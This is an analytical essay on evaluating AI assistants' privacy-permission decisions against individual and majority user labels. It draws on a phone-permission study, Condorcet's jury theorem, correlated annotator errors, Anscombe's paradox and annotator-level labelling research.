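The personalised GPT-4o agreed slightly more with users who had written longer statements. The correlation between statement length and agreement was 0.183, which accounts for about 3% of the variation between users. Length may not be the cause, since people who wrote more may have taken the whole study more seriously. Asking about phones instead of data sharing in general made no significant difference, and neither did using a chatbot instead of a form.

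A personalised model also keeps some of the generic model's tendencies. On 31 of the tasks without a scenario, more than two thirds of participants denied the request. The generic GPT-4o denied 28 of these requests and allowed three. When it was given the users' statements, it denied the 28 requests 91.4% of the time on average, but the other three only 34.8% of the time. The researchers did not study this pattern systematically, but it suggests that a general statement about privacy does not easily change the model's decision on a particular request.

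Showing the model a user's own decisions worked no better. Groschupp and colleagues added up to eight of each user's decisions to the instructions and tested the model on the rest. Agreement fell by about 1%, and the model became stricter. For 71 users who had written concrete suggestions for improvement, adding the suggestions raised agreement by 1%, and adding them along with the eight decisions raised it by 2%. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2026) also reports that giving a model past decisions as examples leads to unreliable and opaque reasoning. It proposes combining the language model with logical rules that determine whether an earlier decision settles a new request.

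### What users said about the models' decisions

When a model disagrees with a user, the user may be the one who is wrong, having misunderstood the request or clicked too fast. Groschupp and colleagues therefore showed participants up to eight decisions that a personalised model had made for them, along with the model's reasons, and asked whether they agreed, collecting 1,446 ratings.

When the model had made the same decision as the participant, 99.44% of the ratings were unsurprisingly positive. The 611 cases in which one had allowed a request and the other had denied it are more informative. Participants now endorsed the model's decision in 48.61% of these cases, rejected it in 42.06%, and were not sure in the rest. The paper's summary describes this as 48% of users, but the percentage refers to cases, and the same participant could endorse the model's decision in some and reject it in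 others.

Participants accepted decisions stricter than their own much more often than more permissive ones. When they had allowed a request (permanently or just once) and the model had denied it, they endorsed the model's decision in about 61% of cases. When they had denied a request and the model had allowed it, they endorsed the model's decision in 27% of cases. In those cases, the most common reason for rejecting the decision was that it ignored their personal preferences.

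Groschupp and colleagues use these ratings to adjust the agreement scores. On the tasks without a scenario, the personalised GPT-4o agreed with users in 70.98% of decisions and disagreed in 29.02%. The researchers had ratings for 195 disagreements on such tasks, and in 107 of them, or 54.87%, the participant endorsed the model. They count that share of all disagreements as correct:

70.98 + 29.02 × 0.5487 = 86.90

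The same method gives 79.95% for the discretionary tasks, 94.50% for the essential ones and 78.85% for the sensitive ones. The paper's conclusion that the models made "correct" decisions in 78% to 95% of cases is based on these figures.

The calculation uses 195 ratings to represent about 3,000 disagreements. The sampling error is tolerable, because a margin of 7 points either way on the 54.87% moves the adjusted score by only 2 points. The rated cases may not be typical, since the researchers picked them to give each participant a mixture of agreements and disagreements. But they do look typical in how often the model was stricter than the user: 64% of the rated disagreements, compared with about 65% of all the personalised GPT-4o's disagreements with users.

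The endorsements are harder to interpret, because participants saw the model's decision with an argument for it but no argument against it. The argument may have told them something they hadn't known, in which case their second answer is better informed than their first and the adjustment is fair. Or it may only have been persuasive, and a well-written argument for the opposite decision would have worked too. The participants' resistance to laxer decisions suggests that they wouldn't agree to every decision. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that few people like to insist on sharing data after an assistant has warned them against it.

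An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some participants an argument for allowing a request and others an argument for denying it. If both groups adopted the position they had read, their endorsements would be worthless as a measure of preference. This study can't separate the explanations because its groups differed only in how people wrote their statements. For now, the 86.90%, unlike the measured 70.98%, is an estimate that depends on how one interprets a change of mind.

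Groschupp and colleagues make a second adjustment for the essential and sensitive tasks, using the expected decisions instead of the ratings. When the personalised GPT-4o disagreed with a user on a sensitive task, the model had denied the request in 85% of cases. Counting these denials as correct raises its score on the sensitive tasks from 55.25% to 93.48%.

That figure is too high if "correct" means following the rule, because it counts every agreement between model and user as a success, including 68 decisions in which both allowed a request that the rule would deny. The personalised GPT-4o made the expected decision in only 86.54% of cases. Combining the two kinds of success is a strange standard, since it credits the model for overruling users when it is stricter than they are, but also for joining them in allowing requests that the rule would deny.

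### Hypothetical requests and real phones

The participants' decisions had no consequences, since no app got anyone's contacts and nobody went without a feature. Groschupp and colleagues point out that this could have made them careless, but that being in a study could also have made them think harder than they would about a real request.

The study had one check on participants' answers, an optional last part in which 184 of them looked up the permissions of some of the apps on their own phones. In 472 cases, a participant had granted a permission on the phone and had also decided on it in the study. Participants allowed the permission in the study in 365 of those cases (77.33%). Overall, they allowed only about 40% of requests without a scenario, so their answers were clearly related to their real settings.

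Still, in 107 cases people used the questionnaire to deny an app a permission that it already had on their phone. They may have forgotten granting it or changed their minds, or they may be stricter in a questionnaire than in life. If they are stricter in a questionnaire, a model that matches their answers would be too strict in use. The researchers also could not confirm any of the denials, which make up more than half of the data, because Android's settings don't distinguish a permission that the user denied from one that the app never requested.

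### Can the model tell when users disagree?

If an assistant could recognise the requests that divide people, it could pass them on to the user instead of deciding everything itself. Groschupp and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own decision, "allow" or "deny". GPT-4o's confidence had a correlation of 0.51 with the share of users who made the majority's decision. This accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so confidence is useful but far from a reliable guide to how divided people are. The correlation was 0.87 on the sensitive tasks, but there were only six of those.

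GPT-4.1, the model with the highest majority agreement, showed no significant correlation. Its confidence was usually high, averaging 96.7% compared with 87.0% for GPT-4o. The researchers could not obtain the probabilities for GPT-5.

The researchers then tested rules for when the personalised GPT-4o should act alone. One rule lets it allow a request only if its confidence is 100%, and deny one only if its confidence is at least 50%. It then handles 64.3% of requests and never allows anything the user denied. But it agrees with users on 70.4% of those requests, the same rate as without the rule, and nearly all of the disagreements are denials of something the user had allowed.

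This is probably because the personalised GPT-4o denied about 64% of all requests, as its results imply. The rule therefore works almost exactly like an assistant that carries out every denial and asks the user whenever it would have allowed a request. Such an assistant can't wrongly allow anything, because it never allows anything by itself. It would save users some interruptions, but about three in ten of its automatic denials would block something they wanted.

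### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all six models in the phone study, so the individual scores are of little use for judging today's assistants. The closest newer evidence is from *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026), which tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It asked the models to predict 9,400 answers that 1,000 people had given in five earlier studies of privacy and AI. It told the models about each person's experience with AI and general attitude to privacy and, for three of the studies, details such as age or gender.

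The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4% of the answers correctly. This is not comparable with the 70% for phone permissions, because most of the questions had four or five possible answers, such as a range from "never share" to "usually share", and a model had to pick the right one. The gain from personalisation is easier to compare. Information about the user raised the same model's accuracy from 36.3%, a gain of about four percentage points, similar to GPT-4o's in the phone study.

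Greater capability alone doesn't seem to close the gap. Flemings and Annavaram found that larger models were barely better than smaller ones in the same family, and that letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer changed its score by less than one point. People's stated attitudes to privacy often predicted their answers less well than their experience with AI did. The researchers attribute this to the privacy paradox, people's well-known tendency to say they care about privacy and then share their data anyway. The phone study had the same problem with participants who wrote one thing and did another.

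## When is the majority's decision a good standard?

In the phone study, most users allowed two sensitive requests that the researchers' written rule would deny. That counts against using majority labels for those requests, but there are two good arguments for using them elsewhere. One is that a majority is more likely to be right than a single person. The other is that when everyone must have the same setting, the majority's choice suits the most people. These arguments need different assumptions, and a researcher who uses majority labels should be able to defend at least one of the arguments.

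### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem is about people voting between two answers. It assumes that one answer is correct whatever the voters think, and that each voter has the same probability p of choosing it, with p above one half. It also assumes that voters err independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is then:

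P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n voters. With three or more voters, P is higher than p and approaches 1 as more people vote.

For three voters and p = 0.6, the formula gives 0.648. The calculation is the same for a panel of three drawn from users who split 60–40, but p means something different. For the panel, p is the share of users who would give the majority's answer, so it is above one half by definition, and drawing people at random makes their answers independent. The result shows only that the panel will probably give the answer most users would give. For a claim about truth, p has to be the probability that a person is right. Random sampling doesn't guarantee that this probability is above one half or that people err independently.

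The weather app's 60–40 vote shows how much depends on the assumptions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right once the votes are in:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵈ)

If Condorcet's assumptions held and each person had a 60% chance of being right, a 60 to 40 vote to deny the request would be right with a probability of 99.97%. But if the 60 people simply dislike the trade, their votes express a preference, which can't be correct or incorrect.

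The formula also shows that a narrow majority is weak evidence. A 3–2 majority is exactly as reliable as a single voter, because its margin is one vote. With 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6.

### Three reviews instead of one

Testing whether a majority is more accurate than a single reviewer requires items whose correct answers don't come from the vote. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, used items at Pinterest that experts had judged against a written content policy. They compared a single review by a trained professional with the majority of three reviews. The majority's F1 was 3.4 points higher in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another.

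F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the policy, and recall is the share of policy-breaking items that the reviewer flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 items break the policy and a reviewer flags 90 items, 72 of them correctly, precision is 80%, recall is 72% and F1 is about 76%. When violations are rare, a reviewer who never flags anything is right about most items but has a recall of zero, so F1 is more useful than the share of correct decisions.

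Majority voting raised precision and recall by about three points each, so the reviewers weren't just flagging more items or fewer. This is good evidence for the method in a setting that suits it, with a written policy and trained reviewers. Pinterest keeps the absolute scores confidential, so we can't tell what share of the errors the extra reviews removed.

The published differences suggest that the reviewers shared some of their errors. In the first policy area, one language model wrongly flagged harmless items at a rate 2.7 points below the single reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. If reviewers erred independently, using the majority of three would have lowered any rate between 2.7% and 45% by about 2.5 points or more, but it lowered the rate by only 1.9 points.

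A majority can also do worse than its best member. In the same tests, a majority of three language models scored 1.8 and 0.6 points below the single human review on F1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.2 and 2.4 points above it. Condorcet's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes all voters are equally good.

### Mistakes that people share

People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared surroundings among the causes that people's votes can have in common. Shared evidence is a particular problem for labelling, because every annotator sees the same description of an item. In Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, adding jurors can give a better idea of what the evidence suggests,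 but it won't correct misleading evidence. Many of the phone study's tasks showed only an app's name and a permission, so adding participants could not have revealed what the app does with the data.

Even a weak correlation between voters takes away most of the benefit of a large panel. According to *Odds Law* (2026), the vote share of n voters with correlation γ varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones by this measure.

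Experiments with language models show how much accuracy a majority can lose when errors are not independent. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three versions of a classifier built on the same model sorted speakers at city council meetings. They were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time. With independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a worse case. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer. The majority of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

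Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace Condorcet's assumptions with weaker ones and show that large groups, though fallible, are still more accurate than small ones. Roughly, the new assumptions allow people to be worse than chance on some questions, as long as they are better than chance by the same amount at least as often. If people are more likely to be right than wrong on 90% of a test's items, and more likely to be wrong on the other 10%, the majority of a huge panel would get about 90% of the items right, and asking more people would not correct the rest.

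*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) reports items of this kind. The two Cisco researchers had four annotators label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of requests for harmful material. The annotators judged whether each conversation involved harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime, using long definitions (the one for harassment is over 300 lines). The researchers gave three language models the same definitions.

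The majority of three annotators and the majority of the three models disagreed in 91 cases about whether the user intended harm. Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 and found two mistakes that annotators made repeatedly. Annotators treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so they didn't count a conversation as non-violent crime if they had already labeled it financial harm. They also flagged things that only sounded harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without checking them against the definition.

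One user asked how to download a copyrighted film for free. The definition of non-violent crime lists piracy, but three of the four annotators didn't flag the request, and there were 100 similar cases. If only one person in four would flag such a request, a majority vote of three people would be right 16% of the time, and a majority vote of five only 10%. By Condorcet's theorem, adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is right less than half the time.

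The annotators were wrong only if we accept Cisco's definition, which lists piracy. Someone who thinks that downloading a film isn't really a crime is expressing an opinion, which counts as an error only because the task was to apply that definition. On harassment, the annotators were probably right and Cisco's first definition too narrow. It missed 26 conversations that they had labelled as harassment, 23 of them unanimously. Most of the 26 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, which fell under an exclusion for political criticism. A revised definition agreed better with the annotators, with an F1 of 0.65 instead of 0.47.

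Political views can also skew a panel's answers. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 crowd workers labeled election posts for things such as hate speech and conspiracy claims, and the study found that their politics influenced their labels. If most of a panel leans one way, its majority label may reflect that leaning more than the post's content.

### One setting for everyone

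The second argument for majority labels applies even when there is no correct answer. A phone maker has to choose one default for every phone that either allows or denies weather apps access to the phone's location. If 60% of buyers would deny access, "deny" suits the most people. Following the majority on each permission separately therefore produces the fewest settings that users would have chosen differently.

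*Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves a general result that the political scientist Douglas Rae had proposed. Simple majority rule gives someone who doesn't know which side they will be on the best chance of agreeing with the group's decision.

A single default is often a reasonable choice even when a company could offer something more personal. In the law article *Deciding by Default*, Cass Sunstein argues that impersonal defaults have significant advantages in complex and unfamiliar areas. Personalised defaults would fit people better, but they require information about each person, which can be expensive to collect and raises privacy questions. A phone assistant, for example, would have to collect personal data to learn how the user feels about sharing such data.

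Majority labels have practical advantages for researchers. They can come from a panel of strangers, so testing a model requires no data about its actual users. Researchers can also reuse the same labels for every new model and easily compare models that answer the same items.

Careless answers do less damage too, as long as they are random. Suppose 80% of people would deny a request, but one participant in ten picks an answer at random without reading. The vote share for "deny" falls to 77%, which lowers the highest agreement with individuals that any model can reach, but the majority label is still "deny". Random answers pull the split towards 50–50 but not past it, although they make a small panel less likely to find the right majority. Habitual answers can do more damage. If 54% would deny a request and one participant in ten always taps "allow", the share for "deny" falls to just under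 49%, and the majority label changes. Shared errors can also undermine the second argument, because the recorded majority may not be what most people would choose if they paid attention.

### Unequal costs and strong preferences

Counting matches treats every error as equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which makes this assumption explicit. May proved that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to changes in people's votes. Treating both options alike isn't always sensible. A criminal jury, for example, starts from a presumption of innocence, which can justify requiring more than a simple majority to convict.

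Permission requests arguably need a presumption as well. A user who finds that the assistant has wrongly denied a request can usually grant it later, but can't take back an address book that a company has already copied. Suppose wrongly allowing a request is three times as bad as wrongly denying it. An "allow" default then does 3 units of harm for each person who would deny, and a "deny" default does 1 unit for each person who would allow, so "allow" is the better default only if more than 75% of people would choose it. When between 50% and 75% of users would allow a request, the majority label is "allow" even though "deny" is the better default.

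Dobi and colleagues faced a similar imbalance when they measured how many views on Pinterest went to content that broke a policy. If one view in 1,000 goes to such content, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless views roughly doubles the measured figure, whereas missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by a tenth. They therefore set up their models mainly to avoid false alarms. For panels of language models, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes a method for choosing how many votes to require, based on how serious each kind of error is and how often the models err together.

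The harm from a wrong decision can also differ between people. Most users may slightly prefer that a weather app find their town automatically, while someone hiding from a violent former partner could be in danger if their location gets out. If a denial would do 1 unit of harm to each of 60 people and a permission would do 2 units to each of 40 others, denying does 60 units of harm in total and allowing does 80, so the minority's choice is better. In general, the minority's choice does less harm if its members would be harmed more than 1.5 times as much on average in a 60–40 split, or more than nine times as much in a 90–10 split.

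One defence of majority rule is that asking people how strongly they feel invites them to exaggerate. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, compare rules that treat everyone equally and give nobody a reason to misstate their preferences. In many situations majority rule gives people the highest expected benefit of all such rules, but when preferences are correlated, another rule can be better for everyone. This defence is weaker for a research study than for an election, because participants in a paid survey won't have to live with the result and have little to gain by exaggerating. Researchers could therefore ask them to rate how much the opposite decision would bother them. Some people would use the scale differently from others, but even rough answers would show whether a minority has much more at stake.

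### When a researcher can defend the majority label

For a question of fact, the researcher needs some evidence that people usually get such questions right. The researcher can get this inexpensively by having experts answer a sample of the items and comparing the panel's majority with their answers, as Snow and colleagues did in 2008. The sample should include each kind of item, and each kind should be checked separately, because a good average could hide a category, such as piracy, in which most annotators get the rule wrong. The annotators should answer alone, and the researcher should treat narrow votes as unresolved.

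For a question of preference, the majority label is defensible if one decision has to serve everyone and the participants resemble the people it will affect. The two possible errors should also be about equally bad, and the minority shouldn't have much more at stake than the majority. If one error is clearly worse, the researcher can require a larger majority for the riskier answer, 75% in the example above, and explain how the harms of the two errors justify that figure.

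On this basis, the majority label is a reasonable standard for the phone study's discretionary requests if the aim is to choose a default setting. It is a poor standard for the sensitive requests, where most users may simply have trusted a familiar brand. The argument for a single default doesn't apply to an assistant that has read a user's privacy statement, because it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer.

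## How can a model match the majority and still disagree with many users?

Majority agreement counts every match as a full success, no matter how many users disagree with the majority's answer. Individual agreement also depends on the size of the majority, and researchers can calculate it from the vote shares alone.

### From vote shares to individual agreement

Take a request with two possible answers, and let p be the majority's share of the vote. A model that gives the majority's answer agrees with a share p of the users, and one that gives the other answer agrees with 1 − p. If N requests all have the same number of human answers, the model's individual agreement is the average of these shares:

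I = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is pᵢ if the model matches the majority on request i, and 1 − pᵢ if it doesn't. (If some requests have more answers than others, they count for proportionally more.)

A generic model gives everyone the same answer, so the most it can get on any request is pᵢ. It reaches its highest possible individual agreement by following the majority every time. This maximum is the agreement ceiling, and it equals the average size of the majority:

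C = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ

*The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) gives the same result for voters deciding on a list of yes-or-no topics. No set of decisions can match more of their opinions than the set that follows the majority on every topic. A model can exceed this level of agreement only by giving different users different answers.

When a model misses the majority on a request, its agreement with users is lower by pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ), or 2pᵢ − 1, than if it had matched the majority. This difference is the margin of the vote. Missing a 60–40 majority therefore lowers agreement on that request by 20 percentage points, and missing a 90–10 majority lowers it by 80.

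Suppose a test has ten requests, five that split users 90–10 and five that split them 60–40. The ceiling is (5 × 90 + 5 × 60) / 10, or 75%. The table shows what four generic models would score.

| Model | Majority agreement | Individual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Matches every majority | 100% | 75% |
| Misses two 60–40 requests | 80% | 71% |
| Misses two 90–10 requests | 80% | 59% |
| Misses all five 60–40 requests | 50% | 65% |

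The two models in the middle each match eight majorities, but one agrees with users 12 points more often because the majorities it missed were close votes. The last model matches only half of the majorities but agrees with users more often than the third model. Majority agreement would therefore rank those two in the wrong order for anyone who cares about agreement with individual users.

The phone study shows how much the size of each majority matters. On the six sensitive tasks, Mistral Medium 3 matched five majorities and GPT-4o matched three, a gap of 33 points in majority agreement. Their individual agreement differed by only 10 points, 61% to 51%, so the majorities on the two extra tasks Mistral matched must have averaged only about 65%. On the essential tasks, both models matched every majority, so their individual agreement of 92% was the highest possible without personalisation.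 The personalised versions could have exceeded that but scored about 91%.

With more than two options, the highest possible agreement rate can be well below half. In the earlier taxi app example, the most common answer got 42 of 100 votes, so a generic model can agree with at most 42% of people. A model that gives a different answer agrees with 13% to 25% of people, depending on which answer it gives.

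### How most users can lose most of the votes

Vote shares don't show which users are in the minority. Suppose five users decide on three requests from the same app:

| | Camera | Contacts | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | allow | deny | deny |
| User 2 | deny | allow | deny |
| User 3 | deny | deny | allow |
| User 4 | allow | allow | allow |
| User 5 | allow | allow | allow |
| Majority | allow | allow | allow |

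The users vote three to two to allow each request, so a model that allows all three has a majority agreement of 100%. Users 4 and 5 agree with all three decisions, but users 1, 2 and 3 each agree with only one, so most users disagree with most of the model's decisions.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this possibility in 1976, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists it as Anscombe's paradox. The pattern of votes in the table comes from *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025), which points out that if the five users voted on all the decisions as a package, the opposite of the majority's decisions would win by three votes to two. An assistant that denied everything would have a majority agreement of zero, yet three of the five users would prefer it if they cared only about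 how many of its decisions matched their own. The assistant that allows everything still has the higher individual agreement, 60% to 40%, because users 4 and 5 agree with it completely.

The paradox requires fairly close votes. It can't occur if the majorities average at least three quarters of the vote, which Wagner (1983) named the rule of three-fourths in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*. In the paradox, more than half of the users disagree with the majority on more than half of the requests, so each of them has an agreement below 50%. Everyone else has at most 100%, so the average over all users, which equals the average majority, has to be below 75%.

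That average is the agreement ceiling, so the rule is useful for evaluating models. In the general version that Fritsch and Wattenhofer describe, a ceiling of at least 1 − α/2 guarantees that the share of users who lose most of the votes is below α. A 90% ceiling therefore guarantees that fewer than a fifth of users disagree with the majority on most requests, while a 75% ceiling guarantees only that fewer than half do.

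This still allows many people to be dissatisfied. The ten-request example has a ceiling of exactly 75%, so Anscombe's paradox can't occur in it. But if 100 people answered, the same 40 could be in the minority on all five close requests, and each of them on one clear request as well. A model that always matched the majority would then agree with those 40 people on only four of the ten requests.

The majority's decisions, taken together, may not match any single user's, even when most users are in the majority on most decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 13 voters and three proposals. Each proposal loses by seven votes to six, although none of the 13 voted against all three. If these were permission requests, a model that denied all three would match the majority on each one but disagree with every user at least once.

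Users also care about some requests more than others. Someone who agrees with the majority on nine requests out of ten may care only about the tenth, such as a request to share their location. Baharav and colleagues extend the three-quarters rule to this situation by weighting each voter's opinion on a topic according to how much the topic matters to that voter. The majority opinions then need three quarters of the total weight, not just three quarters of the votes. A test that records only "allow" or "deny" can't check this condition because it has no weights.

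### The same people in the minority every time

Suppose 100 users decide on ten requests, and every request splits them 90–10. A model that always follows the majority has 100% majority agreement and 90% individual agreement, regardless of which users dissent. If each user dissents exactly once, the model agrees with every user on nine of the ten requests. If the same ten users dissent every time, the model agrees with the other 90 on everything and with those ten on nothing.

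Neither average shows the difference, but researchers who kept each person's answers can easily find it by calculating agreement for each user and reporting the spread. Groschupp and colleagues did this and found that generic models agreed with some phone users on 27% of decisions and with others on 91%.

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) looked for the same kind of unevenness in text labelling. They calculated the kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels for eight tasks on hate speech, sentiment and emotion. Of the 82 annotators who judged whether posts expressed disgust, 27 had a kappa below 0.3. Agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators who judged sentiment.

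The figure for disgust needs some care because few of the posts express disgust, and kappa tends to be low when one answer is rare. The 27 annotators probably agreed with the majority on most posts, where neither found any disgust, and disagreed about which of the remaining posts expressed it. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because joy was also rare, at 4% of labels according to Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, and its majority labels represented most annotators about equally well.

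The kappas overstate agreement in one respect, because an annotator's own label was one of the votes that decided the majority. Each post had only three or four labels on average, so leaving that label out would have lowered the agreement.

### Do the losing votes come from particular groups?

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". It argues that the largest group's judgements overwrite those of people with different experiences.

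The sentiment data support this only weakly. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators had 0.37, while differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant. The standard deviation within each racial group was about 0.26, five times the gap between them, so an annotator's race is a very weak predictor of how often that person disagrees with the majority. The p-value of 0.03 for the racial difference may also be too low, because the test's reported degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 annotators and the dataset has only 1,481.

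Hate speech may illustrate this disagreement better than sentiment, because it affects some groups more than others, while a text's tone rarely does. The minority may also be more likely to be right about hate speech. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of the group a statement targets are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful, since they are the people it would harm and they know most about such harm.

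A small group can hardly ever win a majority vote. In the data Fleisig and colleagues used, five people rated each online comment for offensiveness. If a group makes up 10% of the raters and raters are assigned at random, 59% of comments get no rater from the group, and fewer than 1% get the three needed for a majority. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) warns that recruiting a diverse pool of raters is not enough, because the few people who rate each item often include no one with the relevant background.

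Fleisig and colleagues tried to estimate from the available ratings what the group targeted by a comment would think of it. They trained one language model to predict which group a comment targets, and another to predict how a particular person would rate it from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The second model used the comment, the person's demographic details and their answers to a short survey about their experiences online. They compared it with a baseline that used only the comment.

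The extra information reduced the average error in predicting a person's rating from 0.88 to 0.69. For members of the targeted group, the error in predicting their average rating fell by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59. The method was weak at identifying which groups a comment targeted. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the first model identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time.

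These results are good evidence that disagreement about offensive comments depends on who is rating them, since information about the raters couldn't help predict purely random disagreement. But the results measure prediction error, so they don't show how often the majority overrules the group a comment targets. The baseline's error for single ratings was almost the same for members of the targeted group (0.89) as for all raters (0.88), which suggests that the members' ratings were not unusually far from what one would expect from the comment alone.

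The groups that matter may not be demographic. The survey answers alone lowered the prediction error to 0.79, the same as the demographic details alone. The most useful single question was whether the person thinks toxic posts are a problem. Similarly, a phone study that compared participants only by age and gender could find no difference between groups, even if its most privacy-conscious participants were outvoted nearly every time.

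### Majority labels that contradict each other

So far each user has answered every request, but in most datasets different people label different items. The majority labels can then be inconsistent even if every annotator is consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe two sentences that contain the same phrase. Most of the people who label the first sentence find the phrase offensive, and most of those who label the second don't, so only the first counts as hate speech.

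With small panels, identical requests could often get different majority labels by chance. Suppose two messaging apps make the same request for a user's contacts, 60% of users would deny both, and researchers ask three random users about each. Each panel has a 0.648 probability of a "deny" majority, so the two labels differ with a probability of 2 × 0.648 × 0.352, or about 46%. When they differ, a model that treats the two requests alike gets one label wrong, while a model that happens to treat them differently could match both.

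Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested modelling each annotator's judgements before taking a majority vote. Their data included 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. They trained one model on the majority labels and another to predict each annotator's labels separately, then took the majority of the second model's 18 predictions for each post. They scored both models against the original majority labels. The model that predicted individual annotators' labels had an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the one trained on majority labels, and its score varied less between runs.

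The gain fits the idea that taking a majority vote first discards information about each annotator's consistency, though the researchers say this explanation needs further investigation. Predicting each annotator's labels helped on two of six emotion tasks, and on four after the researchers removed annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

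Someone who labels only a few items gives a model little to learn from, so in *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group annotators who tend to agree. They calculate the agreement between every pair of annotators on the items both have labelled, then use a standard clustering algorithm to sort the annotators into groups, usually three. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, for example, the algorithm sorted 11 annotators into groups of three, three and five. Each group gets its own majority label for an item, and the model learns to predict every group's label. The method needs no demographic information, so it could find a group whose members share only an attitude.

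Belay and colleagues tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages. Many of the datasets had only three annotators, so each annotator counted as a group. The table shows the average macro-F1 for training on majority labels and for the best way of training on the groups' labels. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each possible label.

| Task | Majority labels | Groups' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 55.1 |
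| Emotion | 45.1 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 73.9 |

The improvement in sentiment is less impressive than it looks. In Mozambican Portuguese, 66% of the posts are neutral, so a model that called every post neutral would have an F1 of 79.5 for that label and zero for the other two, an average of 26.5. The model trained on majority labels scored exactly that. In Nigerian Pidgin, Kinyarwanda and Yoruba, it also came within 0.2 points of the score for always giving the most common label, so it had apparently learned nothing in these four languages. Over the other eight languages, training on majority labels was better on average, 52.6 to 48.3.

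The study also can't show whether the method helps people who usually lose the vote. The method takes a majority vote of the labels predicted for each group, and the score measures that vote's agreement with the original majority labels. If a small group disagrees with the other two, the vote may discard its view even if the model has learned it perfectly. Belay and colleagues list the final majority vote as a limitation of their work and suggest scoring models against the annotators' soft labels instead.

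### How much of the disagreement is noise?

A defender of majority labels can rightly reply that some people who disagree with the majority simply made mistakes. Careless answers reduce the highest match rate a model can reach, even when nobody really disagrees. If everyone wants to deny every request but answers one in five at random, a model that always denies is right for everyone but matches only about 90% of the recorded decisions.

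How often each user agrees with the majority can help distinguish carelessness from real disagreement. If everyone is occasionally careless, different people make the mistakes each time, so their agreement rates should be similar after enough requests. Someone who answers everything at random will have a noticeably lower rate, but will still agree with the majority about half the time when there are two options. A rate far below half over many requests is therefore hard to explain by carelessness, and suggests that the person is consistently deciding in some other way.

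Repeatedly disagreeing with the majority doesn't prove that a person wants something different. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate annotators who misunderstand or misapply the task from those who read an unclear instruction differently and those who have different values. An annotator who should judge only a chatbot's reply, but also judges the user's question, could often be in the minority while sharing everyone else's values. Someone who wrongly believes that "allow" on a phone shares their data only once might grant far more requests than other people. Better instructions would bring both of them closer to the majority, but wouldn't change the decisions of someone who understands the request and wants a different answer.

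Oesterling and colleagues try to tell these cases apart without asking annotators for their reasons, because asking is expensive and can produce explanations made up after the fact. Their method records which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, occur in each text, then fits a simple rule that predicts one annotator's labels from those concepts. When the annotators were language models, the rules predicted over 80% of their labels. Comparing two people's rules can show where they disagree, but not always why. The researchers concede that unclear instructions and different values are often hard to tell apart, because clarifying an instruction can mean choosing whose values it follows.

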